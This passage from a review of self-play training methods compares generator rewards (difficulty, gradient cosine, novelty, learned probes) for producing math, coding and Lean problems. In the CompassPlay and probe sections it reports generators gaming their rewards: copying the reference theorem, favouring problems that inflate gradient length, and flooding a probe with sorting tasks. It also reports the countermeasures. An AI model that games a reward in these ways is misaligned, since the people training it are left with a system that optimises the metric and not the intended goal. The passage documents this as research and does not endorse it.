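| Target problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Plus questions from a generator with a difficulty reward | 14.1% | 9.6% |
| Plus SOAR's questions | 18.9% | 12.3% |
| Plus 6,750 human-written questions | 22.0% | 16.2% |

The untrained model solves a few of these problems because it can fail 128 times on a problem that it sometimes solves. If it solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it will fail 128 times in a row about half the time. Even after training with SOAR's questions, the model solved only 1.7% of the MATH problems in a single attempt, up from 0.5% after training with the target problems alone.

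Extra attempts at the target problems did not achieve the same thing. Quadrupling them in direct training brought the MATH score to only 12.4%.

SOAR's lead over direct training is clearer than its lead over the difficulty reward, because results with both kinds of generated question varied a lot between runs. The difficulty reward was less dependable, though, since one of the three generators that used it wrote questions that taught the learners almost nothing. Generators with the difficulty reward also wrote repetitive questions, scoring about 11 on an estimate of the number of distinct ideas in 128 questions, compared with 32 to 35 for SOAR's generators and 35 for the untrained model.

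Before training, the generator could already write useful questions some of the time, and training mostly made it more reliable. Training did not make it better at solving the target problems, so writing a good exercise for a hard problem seems to be a separate skill from solving it.

### Useful questions with wrong answers

SOAR doesn't check the generator's answers. When Sundaram and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge the questions from the successful batches, it rated only 33% of the answers correct and 65% of the questions complete and solvable. One question asked for the value of x given only that f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1), and the generator gave 2 as the answer. Generators with the difficulty reward gave correct answers 55% of the time, but their questions helped the learner less.

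Sundaram and colleagues conclude that, for a stuck learner, clear and varied questions matter more than correct answers. The evidence is indirect, because the sets of questions differed in variety as well as correctness. A better test would correct the answers to one set of questions and train on both versions.

Wrong answers seemed to do more harm in R-Zero than in SOAR, but R-Zero's reward did not depend on real problems. SOAR lowers the generator's reward when a batch makes the learner worse at real problems. In the MATH test, the learners also trained on generated questions for only 64 steps before moving on to real ones with correct answers.

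### Estimating progress from gradients

Each SOAR run used 32 processors for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 processor-hours. *CompassPlay* avoids training copies of the learner by estimating how much a single small training step would help.

The estimate uses the learner's loss, which is high when the learner assigns a low probability to a correct solution. The gradient of the loss has one number for each of the learner's weights, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient.

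Let θ be the learner's weights and L_ref its average loss on the solutions to some reference problems. A generated problem with a verified solution has its own gradient, g. A step of size η on that problem changes the weights to θ − η·g, and the reference loss falls by

L_ref(θ) − L_ref(θ − η·g) ≈ η · (g · g_ref)

where g_ref is the gradient of the reference loss. The dot product g · g_ref multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. The approximation treats the reference loss as a straight slope over the length of the step, so it is good only for small steps.

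The dot product depends on the lengths of the two gradients as well as the angle between them:

g · g_ref = |g| · |g_ref| · cos(angle)

Suppose a model has only two weights and the reference gradient is (3, 4). Three made-up problems would score as follows:

| Problem | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly on target | (3, 4) | 25 | 1 |
| Partly on target, with a long gradient | (12, 0) | 36 | 0.6 |
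| Unrelated | (−4, 3) | 0 | 0 |

The dot product ranks the second problem first because its gradient is longer. A generator could exploit this by writing problems whose solutions the learner assigns low probability, which lengthens the gradient without making the problems more relevant. *CompassPlay* therefore uses the cosine as the reward. However, a problem that would barely change the learner can still receive the maximum reward.

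*GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the same cosine to choose among existing problems and gives another reason to ignore the gradient's length. Common training algorithms rescale the rewards for each question, and the paper proves that, on pass-or-fail problems, this changes the length of the expected gradient but not its direction.

*CompassPlay* compares the cosine and dot-product rewards using one training run for each. Over the last quarter of training, the cosine reward was ahead by 2.3 points on coding and 3.0 on mathematics, although the dot product led on mathematics until about step 160 of 200. This would be consistent with the generator slowly learning to write problems with large gradients, but one run per reward can't establish that.

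Like the difficulty reward, the cosine reward favors only problems that the learner sometimes solves. SOAR can reward a question regardless of its solve rate, as long as the batch containing it helps the learner improve.

### Gains over the difficulty reward

The main test used the coding tasks of *Absolute Zero* and changed only the generator's reward. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems with solutions. The generator never saw them, and the learner still practised only on code. The scores below are averages over the last quarter of training, on three coding benchmarks and five mathematics benchmarks:

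| Generator's reward | Runs | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | – | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| None | 1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty | 3 | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Cosine | 3 | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The cosine beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. The coding gain is large compared with the variation between runs. The mathematics gain is less certain, because the three cosine runs had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. By a rough calculation, the gain is only about 1.5 times its standard error.

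On mathematics, the difficulty reward did no better than giving the generator no reward, 47.7% against 48.0%. The 48.0% figure comes from a single run, and that generator still changed during training because it shared its weights with the learner. Even so, a comparison with the difficulty reward alone would slightly overstate the cosine's contribution on mathematics. On coding, the difficulty reward added about two points.

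Calculating the gradients also slows training. A step took 222 seconds with the cosine reward and 163 with the difficulty reward. After 40 processor-hours each, the difficulty reward was ahead on both coding and mathematics. After about 69, the cosine reward led by 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

*CompassPlay* also compares its method with SOAR, which the researchers had to rebuild from its description. Their version used 109 processor-hours, more than a full run with the cosine, and the model it trained scored below the untrained model on both sets of benchmarks. This is weak evidence against SOAR, because they ran it only once, for 20 rounds instead of up to 200, and departed from the original design in five ways.

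### Copying the theorem behind the reference

A generator can also exploit a reward for progress. In a second experiment, the generator wrote theorems for a learner to prove in Lean. Each prompt contained a theorem that the learner had already proved, and the gradient of that theorem's proof served as the reference.

The generator could now earn a high reward by copying the theorem in its prompt. If it only renames x and y as a and b, the learner can use the same proof, so the two gradients nearly match and their cosine is close to 1. The copy also passes the difficulty test if the learner sometimes fails to prove it.

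The researchers measured copying by overlap, the number of symbols and words the two statements share divided by the number that appear in either. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible conjectures had an overlap above 0.8. With the difficulty reward, fewer than 1% did from iteration 40 onward. In a separate check at iteration 39, 77.5% of the conjectures written for the cosine reward were identical to the original theorem once the names were standardised.

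The coding generator had no such shortcut because it never saw the reference problems.

### What the novelty factor fixed and what it cost

To discourage copying, the researchers multiplied the reward by a novelty factor:

reward = cosine × (1 − overlap)

For example, a copy with a cosine of 0.95 and an overlap of 0.9 earns 0.095, while a new theorem with a cosine of 0.4 and an overlap of 0.3 earns 0.28.

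Copying almost disappeared, staying below 0.5% from iteration 60 to the end of training at iteration 150. The table shows how each part of the reward affected the number of target theorems that the learner proved, averaged over much of the training:

| Generator's reward | Copies at iteration 115 | Targets proved, compared with the difficulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine only | 71% | +3.1 |
| Novelty only | 0% | −7.9 |
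| Cosine × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

Novelty alone did worse than the difficulty reward, because a theorem can be new without being useful. The novelty factor also penalises good problems that resemble the original. A special case or slightly stronger version may be just what the learner needs, but it will share most of its symbols with the theorem in the prompt.

The generator that mostly copied did no worse than the one with the difficulty reward. Its learner also trained on the target theorems in every iteration, so it improved despite the wasted conjectures.

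All these differences are small and come from single runs. At the end, the learner had proved 2,031 of the 3,323 targets with the combined reward and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. *CompassPlay* emphasises that the combined reward reached 2,010 targets after 93 iterations, using 40% fewer processor-hours than the difficulty reward needed. But the learner proved only 21 more targets in the remaining 57 iterations. When progress is this slow, a difference of a few theorems can look like a large saving in time, and another run might give quite a different figure.

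### The choice of reference problems

Anyone who rewards a generator for the learner's progress has to decide what counts as progress. In the coding experiment, the 32 reference problems came from a mathematics collection, and the learner improved more on mathematics than on coding. This would be expected if the reference problems steer the generator, but the researchers did not repeat the experiment with a different reference set.

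The reward that Xiao and colleagues tied to trusted repair tasks was also a cosine, and its reference tasks stayed fixed throughout training.

The mix of reference problems also matters, because their gradients are averaged into one. If 30 of 32 problems are algebra, a generator will get most of its reward from algebra, even if geometry is equally common in use. The average can also become a poor guide as the learner masters the reference problems. The remaining gradient may then reflect the solutions' wording more than the mathematics, but the generator still gets the full reward for matching it, because the cosine doesn't depend on the gradient's length.

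A larger reference set would help but would take more computation. Yang and colleagues use up to 200 problems and recalculate their gradients in every round of selection. In their standard setting, the whole method adds about 65% to the computation, mostly because they score 5,120 candidates to choose 1,280.

SOAR gives some evidence that progress on one set of problems carries over to another. Questions that the generator wrote to improve the learner on HARP raised the learner's score on hard problems from OlympiadBench, a third collection, from 6.9% to 12.0%. However, questions from the untrained generator raised it nearly as much, so most of the benefit of training the generator seems specific to the problems that determined its reward.

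### A probe in place of the learner

Even an ordinary solve rate can take too long to measure. One attempt to repair a bug in a large software project may take tens of minutes, and estimating the solve rate requires several attempts at every bug the generator writes. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced these attempts with a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether a problem is suitably difficult.

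They first had the learner attempt a large collection of generated problems, then trained the probe to pick out those the learner had solved in one to three of eight attempts. The probe reads the internal activity of a frozen copy of the generator as that copy processes the problem. Because the copy is frozen, the generator can raise its reward only by changing what it writes.

The probes scored only 59% to 66% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, but they were still accurate enough to guide the generator. In coding tasks like those in *Absolute Zero*, training the generator with the probe raised the share of suitable problems from 10.1% to 20.0%. Training with the learner's real attempts raised it to only 14.0% and used 53,664 attempts, compared with 22,592 to train the probe. The probe may have worked better because it gives every problem a graded score, whereas the learner's attempts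 gave only a yes or no.

These figures describe the generated problems but don't measure what a learner gains from them. The learner stayed fixed throughout, but if it had improved, a probe trained on its early results would have become outdated.

### Problems that the probe misjudges

The generator soon concentrated on the kinds of tasks the probe favored, and the share of its coding tasks that involved sorting rose from 32% to about 74%. One program sorted a list, calculated running totals and returned the last total, which is the sum of the list. No programmer would add up a list that way, but the program counted as a success because the learner reproduced it in two of eight attempts.

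In software projects, the probe seems to have been better at rejecting easy bugs than impossible ones. The results for projects used in the generator's training were:

| Learner's result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Always repaired the bug | 61% | 18% |
| Sometimes repaired it | 22% | 27% |
| Never repaired it | 17% | 55% |

Most of the bugs that stopped being easy became bugs the learner never repaired. Some of these may still be useful, because the learner made at most three attempts at each bug. On unfamiliar projects, the share of suitable bugs doubled from 9.8% to 19.6%, but the 9.8% represents only six bugs.

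Wolf and colleagues tried two probes, rewarding the generator according to the lower score. This reduced the share of sorting tasks only from 74% to 69%, and the share of suitable problems fell to 17.3%.

Retraining worked better. The researchers trained a second probe to recognise bad problems, using valid problems that the first probe had scored highly but the learner had found too easy or too hard, along with examples from the overused sorting topic. The generator again received the lower of the two scores. Sorting fell to 32% of its tasks, the same as before training, and 15.3% of its problems were suitable, a gain about half as large as the original one.

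The second probe did not work well by itself. A generator trained against it alone avoided sorting, but almost all its tasks were very easy text-manipulation exercises. The learner solved 89% of them in all eight attempts, and only 1.8% of the generator's tasks were suitable.

The retraining result comes from one run with one round of corrections. KataGo's defences also worked against the opponents used in training, but new opponents defeated them. A similar test here could involve training another generator against the corrected probes and trying the problems it produces on the real learner.
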